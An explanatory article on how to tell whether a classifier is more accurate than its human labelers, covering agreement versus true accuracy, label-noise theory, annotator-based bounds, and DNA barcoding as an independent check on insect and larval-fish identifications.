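# Validating classifiers that exceed human labelers using independent measurement channels

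## Human labels, true classes and a second way of measuring

Biologists can identify an insect in more than one way. *BIOSCAN-5M* (Gharaee, Lowe and colleagues, 2024), a public dataset of photographs and DNA from about five million insect specimens, includes an ant from northern California. An ant specialist can examine it under a microscope and identify it from its appearance as *Tapinoma sessile*. A computer program can identify it from the photograph alone. A laboratory can read a short stretch of its DNA and look up which species has that sequence. If the program and the specialist disagree, the DNA can help determine which is wrong.

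The program in this example is a classifier, which assigns each item to one of a fixed set of classes. Most classifiers depend on human labels. A human label is the class a person assigned to an item, whether or not that person was right. During training, an algorithm adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The developers hold back some labeled items, run the finished classifier on them and report how often its answers match the labels, a score that research papers usually call "accuracy". This name is only slightly misleading while the classifier makes many more mistakes than the people who labeled the items. But once the classifier is more accurate than those people, the score counts some of its correct answers as errors. Taxonomists, the biologists who describe and name species, face a similar difficulty when they want to know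 how often they misidentify specimens by eye, and they can use DNA to check.

### Agreement and true accuracy

Agreement is the share of items on which a classifier and a set of labels give the same class. True accuracy is the share of items for which a classifier, or a person, gives the item's true class. Anyone who has the labels can compute agreement, but they can't determine true accuracy from labels that contain errors.

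Valan, Makonyi and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Taxonomic Identification of Insects with Expert-Level Accuracy Using Effective Feature Transfer*, trained a classifier to sort 2,936 beetle photographs into 14 families. The family names came from experts who had submitted the pictures to an online specimen database. The classifier disagreed with the experts on 116 photographs, or 3.95%. After the experiments, the team found that the experts had misnamed seven of the beetles. The classifier had identified four of those seven correctly, but its answers were counted as errors because they didn't match the labels. (Of the other three, one belonged to none of the 14 families, and another was too poorly preserved for the team to identify.) Correcting those four hardly changes the result, because the classifier still made far more mistakes than the experts. Labeling errors like these matter much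 more when the two error rates are close.

The gap between the two quantities has an exact form. A classifier agrees with a label either because both are right or because both give the same wrong class, which is a shared error. The classifier is truly correct either because both are right or because it alone is right. Subtracting one from the other gives:

true accuracy − agreement = (share of items on which only the classifier is right) − (share of items with a shared error)

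Suppose that people have labeled 1,000 specimens and got 950 of them right. Three invented classifiers would then score as follows.

| Classifier | Right where the label is right (of 950) | Right where the label is wrong (of 50) | Shared errors | Agreement | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies every label | 950 | 0 | 50 | 100% | 95% |
| Better than the labelers | 940 | 40 | 6 | 94.6% | 98% |
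| Perfect | 950 | 50 | 0 | 95% | 100% |

The copy ranks first on agreement, although it is the least accurate of the three, and even a perfect classifier cannot score above 95%. *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset paper on detecting when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished talking, applies this reasoning to its own labels. It estimates from 197 clips scored by one listener that 97.1% of the labels are correct, and it warns that a model scoring much higher than that would be agreeing with the labelers' errors. Its best model scores 86.13%, so label quality does not yet limit that model.

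On ImageNet the limit is much closer. ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and its 50,000 validation images have long been a standard test. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) ran 66 classifiers on these images and found 1,892 that every classifier got wrong according to the original labels. Guo then compared those labels with newer, more careful human annotations from *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026). Excluding images on which the new annotators were unsure, the original label was wrong for 61% of the universal failures, against 11.1% of all images. For 71% of these failures, at least one classifier had named something that the new annotators did find in the picture. The new annotations will also contain human errors, but those alone are unlikely to explain an effect this large.

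### Wrong labels and coarse labels

Label noise means errors in labels, and its two kinds need different remedies. Random noise differs from item to item, as when a tired annotator clicks the wrong button. Systematic noise is the same mistake repeated on the same kind of item. Extra annotators help a lot against random noise. If three people each choose between two classes and each errs independently 10% of the time, their majority vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But if all three confuse the same two species, the vote repeats the confusion. Volkov and colleagues make this point about crowdsourced labels. In one of their corrections, ImageNet had labeled a photograph of a sidewinder "Saharan horned viper". The two species evolved their similar appearance separately, and people without training can barely tell them apart, so asking ten more such people would probably not have helped.

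A classifier can also learn the systematic noise in its training labels. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a benchmark of computer code, describes a 2021 study by Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller in which larger networks reproduced the systematic label errors in their training data. Volkov and colleagues' results fit this account. On single-class images whose original label was right, EVA-02, an image classifier trained on ImageNet's labels, scored 96.9% and the general-purpose model GPT-5.4 scored 80.9%. On the 2,763 single-class images whose original label was wrong, EVA-02 scored 35.6% and GPT-5.4 scored 46.1%. However, the annotators could see suggestions from language models while they checked their work, which may have biased the new labels in favor of such models.

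A coarse label is correct but less specific than wanted, like the genus name *Tapinoma* for the Californian ant when the question is which species it belongs to. Most labels in insect collections are coarse. In BIOSCAN-5M, 95.8% of specimens have a family name, 23.8% a genus name and only 9.2% a species name. Sometimes the photograph shows too little detail for a more specific label. For *A multi-modal dataset for insect biodiversity with imagery and DNA*, Orsholm, Quinto and colleagues (2025) photographed whole trap catches of up to 3,228 arthropods at a time, so each animal appeared tiny, with few visible details. They added "microlepidoptera", an informal name for small moths from 14 superfamilies, to their list of permitted labels. If a classifier names the species of such a moth, this label can confirm only that the species belongs to the right general group.

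### Identification by appearance

Taxonomists traditionally identify specimens by morphology, the form and structure of the body. They place each animal in a hierarchy of ranks, from order through family and genus to species, and identification gets harder at the lower ranks. Most people can learn to recognize insect orders with some training, but reliable identification to species may take years of specialization in one group.

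Classifying specimens from photographs is difficult partly because photographs hide features an expert would use. Valan and colleagues also tested their method on three closely related species of flower-visiting beetle, *Oxythyrea*, which differ in the white spots on their backs and in how hairy they are. Experts cannot tell some North African specimens apart with certainty from above. They need to see the underside, and the shape of the genitalia and the place of collection also help. Dominik Vondráček, a member of the team who had studied the genus for eight years, identified 95% of the photographs correctly, partly because he remembered some of the specimens, while the classifier identified 97% correctly.

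The classifier was better than Vondráček at identifying beetles from photographs. The labels were his own identifications, made with the actual beetles and their collection records in front of him. Because those labels served as the truth, the test could not show whether the classifier was more accurate than they were.

Experts cannot reliably tell cryptic species apart by appearance, even with the whole animal in hand, although the species may differ clearly in their DNA. A milder form of this problem affects classifiers on a large scale. Using 47,260 BIOSCAN-5M specimens from 4,363 species, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues (2026), in *InfoTaxa*, measured how much uncertainty about the species remained after a model had processed a photograph. The remaining uncertainty was equivalent, on average, to a choice among 4.5 equally likely species. Adding the specimen's DNA reduced this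 to 1.1.

### DNA barcoding

In *Biological identifications through DNA barcodes* (2003), Hebert, Cywinska and colleagues proposed that one short piece of DNA could be the basis of a system for identifying all animals. They chose part of COI, a gene in the small amount of DNA carried by mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. To test the idea, they sequenced one individual from each of 200 closely related species of moths and butterflies, then used the sequences to identify further specimens, all correctly. Biologists now call this standard stretch a DNA barcode. In insects it is typically 658 bases, or chemical "letters", long.

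The laboratory starts with a tissue sample, and an insect leg is enough, according to *DNA barcoding*, a guide from the International Barcode of Life consortium (iBOL). Orsholm and colleagues took one leg from each insect longer than about 5 mm and kept the rest of the body for photographs and later study.

After extracting the DNA, the laboratory copies the barcode region with the polymerase chain reaction (PCR). Short pieces of synthetic DNA, called primers, attach at either end of the region, and repeated cycles of heating and cooling double the number of copies until there are millions. Primers can carry a tag unique to each specimen. In *Losing a non-native, gaining an endemic*, which describes a new ant species from Cyprus, such tags allowed the laboratory to mix the DNA of many insects, sequence it in one run and sort the results by specimen.

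A sequencing machine then reads the order of the bases. Orsholm and colleagues obtained a sequence from 97.5% of their individual specimens, but only 89.6% passed the checks for quality and contamination.

To turn a sequence into a name, the laboratory compares it with a reference library, a database of DNA sequences from specimens that already have names. The main one for animals is the Barcode of Life Data System (BOLD). *Species identification, discovery, and biomonitoring* explains that a BOLD record links a sequence to the specimen it came from, where and when the specimen was collected, and who identified it. Software finds the closest match, and the researchers accept its name if the similarity exceeds a threshold they choose. *DNA barcoding unveils skate (Chondrichthyes: Rajidae) species diversity*, a survey of fish on sale in Ireland and the UK, required 98% similarity, on the grounds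 that sequences more than 2% apart very likely belong to different species. *Shedding light on dark taxa*, a study of parasitoid wasps, accepted 97%. For a barcode of 658 bases, the first threshold allows about 13 mismatches and the second about 20.

A specimen without a close match is still useful. BOLD groups similar sequences into presumed species and gives each group a code, which for the Californian ant is BOLD:AAA3908. A group can have a code long before anyone gives it a scientific name, which is why 99.7% of BIOSCAN-5M specimens have a code but fewer than a tenth have a species name.

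Barcodes carry much more information about species than photographs. *CLIBD* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) identifies an insect by finding the most similar labeled record, using either its photograph or its barcode. For species in its training data, matching by photograph gave the recorded order 99.7% of the time but the recorded species only 59.3% of the time. Matching by barcode gave the recorded species 95.6% of the time. Barcodes also have faults, and some species share identical ones, as the DNA Learning Center notes in its teaching protocol.

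### Independent channels

An independent channel is a second way of measuring the same property, whose errors have different causes from those of the labelers and the classifier. A second annotator looking at the same photograph is a poor candidate, because whatever misled the first is likely to mislead the second. For the snake photograph, Volkov and colleagues used a better channel when they confirmed their correction by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist based in Utah, far from the Sahara. This evidence is fallible, since the biologist may have taken the photograph while traveling, but the resemblance between the two snakes has no effect on where the photographer lives.

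Statisticians call a stricter version of this idea conditional independence. It holds when, among items of the same true class, an error by one measurement makes an error by another neither more nor less likely. Suppose 1,000 cartons of milk have all gone sour, the printed date wrongly suggests that 100 of them are fresh, and a person sniffing the milk misses the sourness in 50. If the errors are conditionally independent, the person misses 5% of the misdated cartons, the same rate as for the others, so both checks fail on about five cartons. Two people who both read the date would be wrong about the same 100 cartons. The restriction to sour milk matters because, across all cartons, fresh and sour, the two checks will usually agree simply by being fairly accurate. That agreement is little evidence of whether they fail together.

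DNA looks promising by this standard. Poor light or a hidden underside can mislead someone identifying an insect from a photograph without affecting its DNA sequence, and a contaminated sample does not change the insect's appearance. But a sequence does not come with a name, so DNA identification relies on a reference library, where the names usually come from morphology. In the longhorn beetle library described in *From Traps to Taxa*, for example, specimens were identified by morphology before one or two legs were sequenced. Barcodes can also influence the names. When Gharaee and colleagues found specimens with identical barcodes but different names, they edited the names to make them consistent. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, who worked with those names, caution against treating barcode identifications as independent truth.

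A channel that repeats the labelers' mistakes will understate the accuracy of a classifier that is better than they are, and one that shares the classifier's mistakes will make the classifier look better than it is. What must be true of a second channel before it can show that a classifier is better than its labelers?

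## Detecting from human labels alone that a model has passed its labelers

A second measurement channel takes time and money, and most developers already have human labels. They may first want to know whether those labels alone can show that a model is more accurate than its labelers. The labels can show this if the model and the labelers make mistakes independently. But a model trained on human labels may have learned some of the labelers' mistakes. The same calculations can then give the wrong answer, and developers can't tell from the labels that it is wrong.

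### Agreement when errors are independent

Let a be the share of labels that are right, m the model's true accuracy and K the number of classes. Assume that errors are conditionally independent, and that a mistaken labeler or model is equally likely to choose any of the K − 1 wrong classes. The label and the model are then both right on a share am of the items. They are both wrong on a share (1 − a)(1 − m), and on one in K − 1 of those items they happen to choose the same wrong class. Adding the two gives:

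expected agreement = am + (1 − a)(1 − m)/(K − 1)

If the labels on a two-class task are 90% accurate, a model is 97% accurate, and their errors are independent, both are expected to be right on 87.3% of items and both wrong on 0.3%, so they agree on 87.6%. Anyone who takes the labels as the truth will think the model is wrong on about one item in eight, when it is wrong on about one in 33. A model that copies every label would rank above it with 100% agreement, despite being only 90% accurate.

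Among models whose errors are independent of the labels, however, the more accurate ones still agree with the labels more often. In the example, each extra percentage point of true accuracy adds 0.8 points of agreement. Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, checked an equivalent formula on the MNIST handwritten digits. They trained a neural network after randomly corrupting 36% of the labels. Throughout training, the network's true accuracy and its agreement with the corrupted labels stayed very close to the predicted straight line, on which a perfect network would reach only 64% agreement.

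The formula also predicts how often people agree with each other. Two labelers who are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of the items, so the 97% model agrees with each of them more often than they agree with each other. Many researchers believed that agreement between annotators was a ceiling on any model's score. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) reports that a 2017 review by Boguslav and Cohen found no evidence for this belief and found 20 systems that had exceeded the supposed ceiling.

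Richie and colleagues then reproduced the effect in a simulation. Two artificial annotators sorted numbers into two classes. Each was more likely to call a larger number positive, but every decision was partly chance. A simple model trained on 1,000 of their labels scored 0.67 against the annotators' labels on the F1 scale, which penalizes both false alarms and missed positives. The annotators scored only 0.58 against each other. The model scored higher because it always gave the more likely answer, while the annotators sometimes gave the other one by chance.

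In a further experiment, one annotator was more inclined than the other to say "positive". The model learned a threshold between theirs, so it agreed with each annotator more than they agreed with each other. A compromise between two people with opposite leanings can agree well with both, whether or not the correct threshold lies between theirs. High agreement is therefore a weaker sign that the model has surpassed its labelers than it first appears.

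### How a model can exceed its training labels

Random errors tend to cancel out during training if there are enough labels. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with eight points in a plane, four in each class. Every time someone labels a point, the label has a one-in-four chance of being wrong. With eight labels, about one per point, the model that fits them best reproduces them, errors included, and is right about 75% of the time. With 32 labels, many points have contradictory labels, so no model can match them all, and the best-fitting model predicts the majority label at each point. This gives the right class for all eight points, even though the model matches only 75% of its training labels.

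A real dataset seldom has many labels for the same photograph, but it has many similar photographs. A model that treats similar photographs alike averages their labels, much as it would average many labels for one photograph.

Averaging does nothing about systematic errors. If labelers call every pale wolf a dog, a thousand more photographs of pale wolves will only reinforce the mistake. A model trained on plenty of human labels is therefore likely to avoid the labelers' careless slips while keeping many of their misconceptions. (AI researchers study a related case, in which a weaker model supplies the labels, under the name weak-to-strong generalization.)

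### Choosing the best model with noisy labels

Chen and colleagues prove that noisy labels can be used to identify the best possible classifier under a common model of label noise. In this model, the chance of each labeling error depends only on the item's true class. A labeler may confuse wolves with dogs more often than cats with dogs, but every wolf has the same chance of being labeled a dog. The theorem also requires that items in each class receive the correct label more often than any one wrong label. Under these conditions, if a perfect classifier exists, it has the highest expected agreement with the labels.

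The proof applies the same argument to each class separately. Suppose labelers have a 60% chance of labeling any given wolf picture "wolf" and a 40% chance of labeling it "dog." A classifier that answers "wolf" for a wolf picture then matches the label 60% of the time, while one that answers "dog" matches it 40% of the time. The correct answer is therefore the most likely to match the label for every wolf picture.

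The guarantee covers the perfect classifier but does not put imperfect ones in the right order. Suppose there are 500 dogs and 500 wolves, and the labelers recognize every dog but call 40% of the wolves dogs at random:

| Classifier | Dogs right (of 500) | Wolves right (of 500) | True accuracy | Agreement with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 500 | 500 | 100% | 80% |
| Misses a few dogs | 450 | 500 | 95% | 75% |
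| Misses many wolves | 500 | 300 | 80% | 76% |

The classifier that misses many wolves scores one percentage point higher than a much better one. Chen and colleagues do bound how bad such a mistake can be. A classifier's true error rate is at most its shortfall from the highest possible agreement, divided by the smallest gap between the share of correct labels and the share of any one wrong label within a class. Here the shortfall is 4 points and the smallest gap is 20 points (60% minus 40%), so the error rate can be at most 20%, which is also the actual rate.

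Toner and Storkey show that choosing the classifier that agrees most with the labels is guaranteed to pick the best of any set only when all wrong labels are equally likely and the error rate is the same for every item. In one of their tests, 42% of the labels were wrong and each class had its own typical wrong label. The decision tree that scored best on those labels had a true accuracy 18% below that of the most accurate tree. Neural networks did much better than the theory guarantees. When they used noisy labels to decide when to stop training a network, it did about as well as with clean labels in 93% of their settings. They regard their theory as incomplete because it does not explain this success.

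The theorem also fails when most labels for a class are wrong. If the labelers called 60% of the wolves dogs, a perfect classifier would agree with 70% of all labels, and one that always answered "dog" would agree with 80%. It fails, too, when errors depend on the individual item, for example if labelers always mislabel pale wolves.

*Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) gives an exact condition for comparing two classifiers on a two-class task. Their scores can differ only because of items that exactly one of them gets right. Suppose that, out of 1,000 items, only the better classifier is right on 80 and only the worse one is right on 20. If the labels are 90% right in both groups, the better classifier scores 48 items higher. But if the worse classifier has learned the labelers' mistakes, the labels will be less reliable than usual on the items it gets wrong. If they are right on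 55% of the 80 items and 95% of the 20, the worse classifier scores ten items higher.

### Two bounds that need no true answers

In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2023) tried to determine whether a model is more accurate than its labelers from several people's labels, without the true answers. They calculated an upper bound on the average annotator's true accuracy and a lower bound on the model's. If the model's lower bound is higher than the annotators' upper bound, the model is more accurate than the average annotator.

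The human figure starts from the fact that two annotators always agree when both are right. Xu and colleagues assume that if one annotator is right about an item, another is at least as likely to be right as usual. This is plausible because some items are easy for everyone. It follows that two annotators are both right at least as often as the product of their accuracies, so they also agree at least that often. Averaged over all pairs of annotators, the product becomes the square of the average accuracy. Taking the square root gives:

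average annotator's true accuracy ≤ √(average pairwise agreement)

Strictly, the average must include each annotator paired with themselves, at 100% agreement. This makes the bound loose when there are few annotators. Xu and colleagues therefore also report an approximate bound that leaves these pairs out, which is lower and usually closer to the truth. It can be slightly too low if the annotators differ in skill.

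For the model, they first combine the annotators' labels, for example by majority vote. Where the combined label is right, the model agrees with it exactly when the model is right too. Where the combined label is wrong, the model can agree only by repeating the error. Xu and colleagues assume that on those items the model is at least as likely to give the true class as any single wrong class, including the one people chose. The model then repeats an error no more often than it avoids one by giving the true class, so:

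model's agreement with the combined labels ≤ model's true accuracy

In a two-class task with three independent labelers who are each 90% accurate, any two labelers agree 82% of the time. The approximate human bound is 90.6%, and the strict bound is 93.8%. An independent model that is 97% accurate agrees with the majority vote 94.4% of the time, which exceeds both bounds.

The full procedure has four steps:

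1. Calculate the human bound, U, from N labeled items.
2. Calculate the model's agreement with the combined labels, L, on the same number of items.
3. Check that L is greater than U.
4. Work out how likely it is that the result is due to chance in the choice of items.

The last step is to choose two safety margins, t_u for the people and t_l for the model, that together fill the gap between the bounds, so that L − t_l = √(U² + t_u). The confidence that the model is really better is at least 1 − exp(−2N·t_u²) − exp(−2N·t_l²), which rises quickly with the number of items, N.

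#### Tests and results

To test the bounds, Xu and colleagues created two tasks with known answers. For each task, they generated 100 images containing 20 to 40 colored shapes and asked ten online workers which color or which shape was the most common. The average worker was 83.6% accurate on colors and 54.2% accurate on shapes. All the bounds fell on the correct side of the true accuracies. The stronger of two image models exceeded both the approximate and the strict human bound with more than four annotators on colors and more than six on shapes.

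The assumption about the model held as well. When the workers' combined answer was wrong, both models were always right on color images, while on shape images the weaker model was right 57.9% of the time and the stronger one 89.5%. But this was an easy test. The models had learned from computer-generated images and apparently not from any worker's answers, so they had no chance to learn the workers' mistakes.

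Xu and colleagues then applied the procedure to published results on two language datasets. The task in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) is to classify how positive or negative a sentence is, using either two or five classes, and each item has three annotators. The task in the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and each item has five annotators.

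| Task | Test items | Approximate human bound | Strict human bound | Highest model bound | Confidence, using the approximate bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, two classes | 1,821 | 0.939 | 0.960 | 0.971 | 62% |
| SST, five classes | 2,210 | 0.660 | 0.790 | 0.591 | did not pass |
| SNLI | 10,000 | 0.879 | 0.904 | 0.919 | 99.99% |

These results are dated, since the models are from 2020 or earlier. SNLI is the strongest case, but the near-certainty depends on using the approximate human bound. With the strict bound of 0.904, the same formula gives only about 70% confidence.

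The models' failure on five-class SST does not show that people were better. The approximate bound implies that two annotators agreed on only about 44% of the sentences. When labels are this noisy, even a perfect model might not pass, because it can match the combined labels only as often as those labels are right.

### When the model has learned its labelers' errors

Xu and colleagues call their assumption about the model mild and note that even random guessing satisfies it. But a trained model can do worse than random guessing on items that people usually get wrong, because it has learned their answers.

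Suppose five people label 1,000 photographs of dogs and wolves. On 800, each person is right 98% of the time. The other 200 show pale wolves, which each person labels as dogs 70% of the time. A model trained on many such labels gets the 800 ordinary photographs right but calls every pale wolf a dog, because "dog" is the most common label for pale wolves.

The model agrees with the majority vote on 96.7% of the photographs, which is above both human bounds, 94.1% and 95.3%. With enough photographs, the procedure would give near-certainty that the model is better than the average person. But the model's true accuracy is 80%, and the average person's is 84.4%.

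No analysis of the labels could expose this mistake. If the 200 animals were really pale dogs, and the people and the model gave exactly the same answers as before, the average person would be 92.4% accurate, the model would be perfect, and the procedure's conclusion would be correct. Because the labels and the model's answers are identical in the two cases, more annotators of the same kind or a more sophisticated formula would not help, and someone has to find out what the animals are. Xu and colleagues recommend obtaining some true answers, where possible, to check their assumptions.

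Something similar may have happened with recordings of the brain's electrical activity (EEG). In *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024), models trained to tell normal from abnormal recordings exceeded the usual level of agreement between experts on the TUAB dataset. The paper attributes this to the labels coming from a single team of raters, whose judgment a model can learn to reproduce. It recommends collecting judgments from a wider range of experts or data on clinical outcomes. Clinical outcomes are more independent, since experts with similar training may share misconceptions.

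The assumption may also fail on ImageNet. EVA-02 gave the right class for only about a third of the single-class images that Volkov and colleagues relabeled, so it may well have repeated the old, wrong label more often than that.

Comparing models with each other can reveal some human errors with little effort, but it cannot reveal an error that the models share with the human labeler, because nobody disagrees on those clips. In *TamilEOT*, seven AI models labeled 197 telephone clips, and all seven contradicted the human listener in the same direction on three of them. A second listen found that the models were right.

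Even when both assumptions hold, the procedure compares the model with the average annotator. In the example with three independent labelers, the model is 97% accurate, but a majority vote of the labelers is 97.2% accurate. A specialist could also be far more accurate than the average online worker. The word "superhuman" in the paper's title is therefore too strong for what the procedure can establish.

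### Later tests of whether a model can replace a person

More recent work tends to test whether a model can replace an annotator, which is easier to establish than higher accuracy. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a test for large language models that needs at least three annotators and between 50 and 100 items. It sets aside one annotator at a time and checks, item by item, whether that person or the model is closer to the remaining annotators. The model passes if it does significantly better than at least half of the annotators, after a small allowance for being cheaper and a correction for repeated testing. On nine of ten datasets, at least one of the six language models passed.

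*AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the idea to datasets in which different people labeled different items. It repeatedly draws a sample of items with three human labels each, replaces one label with the model's, and checks that agreement within the group does not fall noticeably. Neither test requires a true answer, so both have the same limitation as the bounds. The model that mistakes pale wolves for dogs would do well on the alternative annotator test because it usually agrees with the other annotators.

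A more basic mistake is to compare a model's agreement with a consensus to the agreement between individual labelers. Any competent judge will agree more with a consensus because it contains fewer random errors. If all labelers are independent and 90% accurate on a two-class task, pairs agree 82% of the time, but a fourth, equally accurate labeler agrees with the majority vote of the other three almost 88% of the time.

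Several recent papers caution against treating higher agreement scores as proof that a model has passed its labelers. *NegT2IBench* (2026), a test of whether image generators follow negations, compares each annotator with the majority of the other two, but compares automatic evaluators with the majority of all three. The paper says that an evaluator with the higher score is not necessarily more reliable than a human. In *SciFigQual-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific figures, an AI agent was within one point of the average human rating 93.4% of the time, while two individual raters were that close to each other only 71.5% of the time. The paper cautions against using such numbers to call the agent superhuman at checking captions.

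The bounds from Xu and colleagues account for this difference and are harder to pass. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people and an AI judge scored 168 images. The judge matched the human consensus on 67.9% of the images, while pairs of people matched each other on an average of 57.6%. The paper concludes that replacing the judge with a fifth person would not make the measurements more reliable. That may well be right, but the judge would not count as better than the average person under the bounds, because its score of 0.679 is well below 0.759, the square root of 0.576.

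Label quality also matters. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) reports models that outscored people on items with uncertain labels but did much worse than people on items with reliable labels. When labels are mostly noise, experts and non-experts get similar scores, and a small lead over people means little. Reporting results separately for reliable and unreliable labels would make such cases easy to spot.

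### Labels with no truth behind them

All of this assumes that items have true classes, which someone could dispute for a task like sentiment classification. If a film review is positive simply because readers find it positive, then readers as a group cannot be wrong about it, and a model cannot be better than people at recognizing positive reviews.

One reply is to define the correct label in terms of people's opinions. Dorner and Hardt take it to be the label that a majority of all possible annotators would choose. An individual can still be wrong about this, and a model might predict it more accurately than the average individual does. So the claim that a model has passed its labelers still means something for SST, although it means less than it would for beetles.

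Under this definition, systematic errors that most people share also stop counting as errors. If 70% of the population would call a pale wolf a dog, then the correct label is "dog", and the model in the earlier example is perfect. That is absurd for wolves but may be acceptable for the tone of a film review. The only way to check a label defined this way is to ask more people from the same population.

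For some tasks, even a majority view may be the wrong target. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to measuring agreement, notes that disagreement can reflect real ambiguity, and recommends comparing models with a range of human perspectives instead of one set of reference labels. *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (2026) argues that judgments of how similar two stories are depend on how the reader interprets them. Agreement between human annotators on its benchmark was only 0.33 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), although the dataset kept only difficult cases. Language models playing different readers reached 0.42. Low agreement between people is what one would expect if several readings are reasonable. The models' disagreement is weak evidence of this because the researchers had given them different perspectives.

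Labelers can also disagree because they are answering different questions. *TamilEOT* first used a simple rule to label pauses where the speaker had not finished, and a human listener agreed with only 44.4% of those labels. The rule was closer to a test of whether the speaker intended to continue, while the listener judged whether the sentence was complete. A pause between two sentences by the same speaker gets a different label under each question. Both questions have reasonable answers, so the low agreement did not mean that the pauses had no correct label.

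Many tasks fall between classifying sentiment and identifying species. Whether one sentence follows from another, as in SNLI, depends partly on logic and partly on how people use words. A useful way to place a task is to ask whether a later discovery could show that all the labelers were wrong. A patient's illness could show this for an EEG recording, and a DNA sequence could show it for a beetle, but it is hard to think of a discovery that could show it for the tone of a film review.

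## How taxonomists check identifications by eye against DNA

Fish larvae are among the hardest animals to identify by eye. Closely related species look alike soon after hatching, and a single species can change so quickly that people mistake its growth stages for different species. Laboratories often disagree about the same larva, and comparing their answers doesn't show which is right. In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Morphological Identification of Larval Fishes*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2013) asked five laboratories in Taiwan to identify the same 100 larvae, then checked their answers against DNA.

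### Five laboratories and one hundred larvae

The team caught the larvae around Taiwan between 2006 and 2008, using nets and light traps. It chose 100 morphotypes, or kinds that differed in appearance, from the catch. It photographed and measured the specimens, then sent them to the five laboratories in turn. Each laboratory worked independently and could leave a larva unidentified at any rank. All five examined the same larvae, so none had an easier set.

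The team began sequencing only after every laboratory had answered, so the DNA results could not influence the answers. It then searched for the closest matches to the COI barcodes in the BOLD reference library and in a smaller library of its own, which covered about a third of Taiwan's fish species.

Under fixed thresholds, a DNA match with more than 99% similarity identified a specimen to species, 92–99% only to genus, and 85–92% only to family. Without such a rule, a researcher might accept a weak match when it agreed with a respected colleague's identification and reject an equally weak one when it did not.

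The weakest step was choosing substitutes for the 30 smallest morphotypes. Cutting tissue from these larvae could have destroyed them, so for each one the team chose a second larva that looked the same and came from about the same date. If the look-alike belonged to another species, a laboratory could lose credit for a correct answer. The substitutes were sound in at least three cases. One laboratory had given different names to the two larvae of a pair, but their barcodes showed they were the same species.

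DNA could not identify 13 of the 100 larvae. PCR, which copies the barcode region, failed for 12 of them, and the other had no match close enough to give even a family. DNA gave the family for all of the remaining 87, the genus for 79 and the species for 69. Ko and colleagues scored the laboratories at each rank only on the larvae that DNA had identified to that rank. This probably raises the laboratories' species-level scores slightly, because the larvae that DNA could place only in a family mostly came from groups that are also difficult to identify by eye, which is one reason the library has so few named sequences for them.

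### Accuracy with and without the blanks

On average, the laboratories gave the correct family for 80.1% of the larvae, the correct genus for 41.1% and the correct species for 13.5%, counting "unidentified" as a wrong answer. Without the unidentified larvae, the averages rise to 75.4% for genus and 43.7% for species.

Results differed greatly between laboratories, which the averages don't show. In the table below, the first three columns of results count blanks as errors, and the numbers of species names are calculated from the published percentages.

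| Laboratory | Family correct | Genus correct | Species correct | Species names given (of 69) | Correct names among those given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 79.3% | 34.2% | 10.1% | 23 | 7 (30.4%) |
| B | 87.9% | 72.8% | 34.1% | 66 | 23.5 (35.6%) |
| C | 75.9% | 15.2% | 2.9% | 5 | 2 (40.0%) |
| D | 71.3% | 45.6% | 10.1% | 28 | 7 (25.0%) |
| E | 86.2% | 38.0% | 10.1% | 8 | 7 (87.5%) |

(Laboratory B's half point presumably comes from a morphotype for which it gave two specimens different names.)

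Laboratories A, D and E have the same species score, 10.1%, because each named seven species correctly. But E offered only eight names, while D offered 28 and got three quarters of them wrong, so E's names were much more reliable than D's.

Leaving out the blanks shows this difference, but it also rewards a laboratory for answering only the easy cases. C's two correct answers were *Mene maculata* and *Microcanthus strigatus*, whose larvae are so distinctive that all five laboratories recognized them. The 43.7% average has another weakness because it gives E's eight names as much weight as B's 66. If all 130 names count equally, 36% were correct.

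The more useful figure depends on the purpose. A fisheries survey that needs a species for every larva should count blanks as failures. Someone deciding whether to trust a name on a label needs to know how often the names laboratories give are right. Ko and colleagues recommend stopping at the family when in doubt, and E's results support this advice. They also put the risk of an incorrect species identification at 66–97%, but this range includes blanks, which don't mislead anyone.

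Later readers can easily miss that unidentified specimens were excluded. *Identification of pre-flexion fish larvae from the western South Atlantic* (Pozzobon, Ready and colleagues, 2024) quotes the averages as about 75% for genus and 43% for species without mentioning that these exclude unidentified larvae. Readers could conclude that the laboratories named almost half of the species correctly, when they named about one in seven. The exclusion can have a large effect even when no identification was wrong. *Comparative Analysis of Lepidopteran Community Structure Using DNA Metabarcoding* (2026) reports that identification by appearance agreed with DNA for 41 of 50 moths and butterflies, or 82%. The other nine lacked adequate morphological information, and excluding them would raise the agreement to 100%.

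### A reference library that keeps changing

The same identification can score differently against the same DNA sequence a few years later. When Ko and colleagues first searched the reference library in 2009, they found a species match for 56 larvae. By 2012 they found one for 69, because other researchers had added more fish. The match for one larva also changed. In 2009 its sequence was a 99.84% match to the scorpionfish *Sebastapistes strongia*. In 2012 it was an equally close match to another scorpionfish, *Parascorpaena mossambica*, probably because someone had corrected the library. A laboratory that had chosen the first name would therefore have been marked wrong if its answer was checked against the later search.

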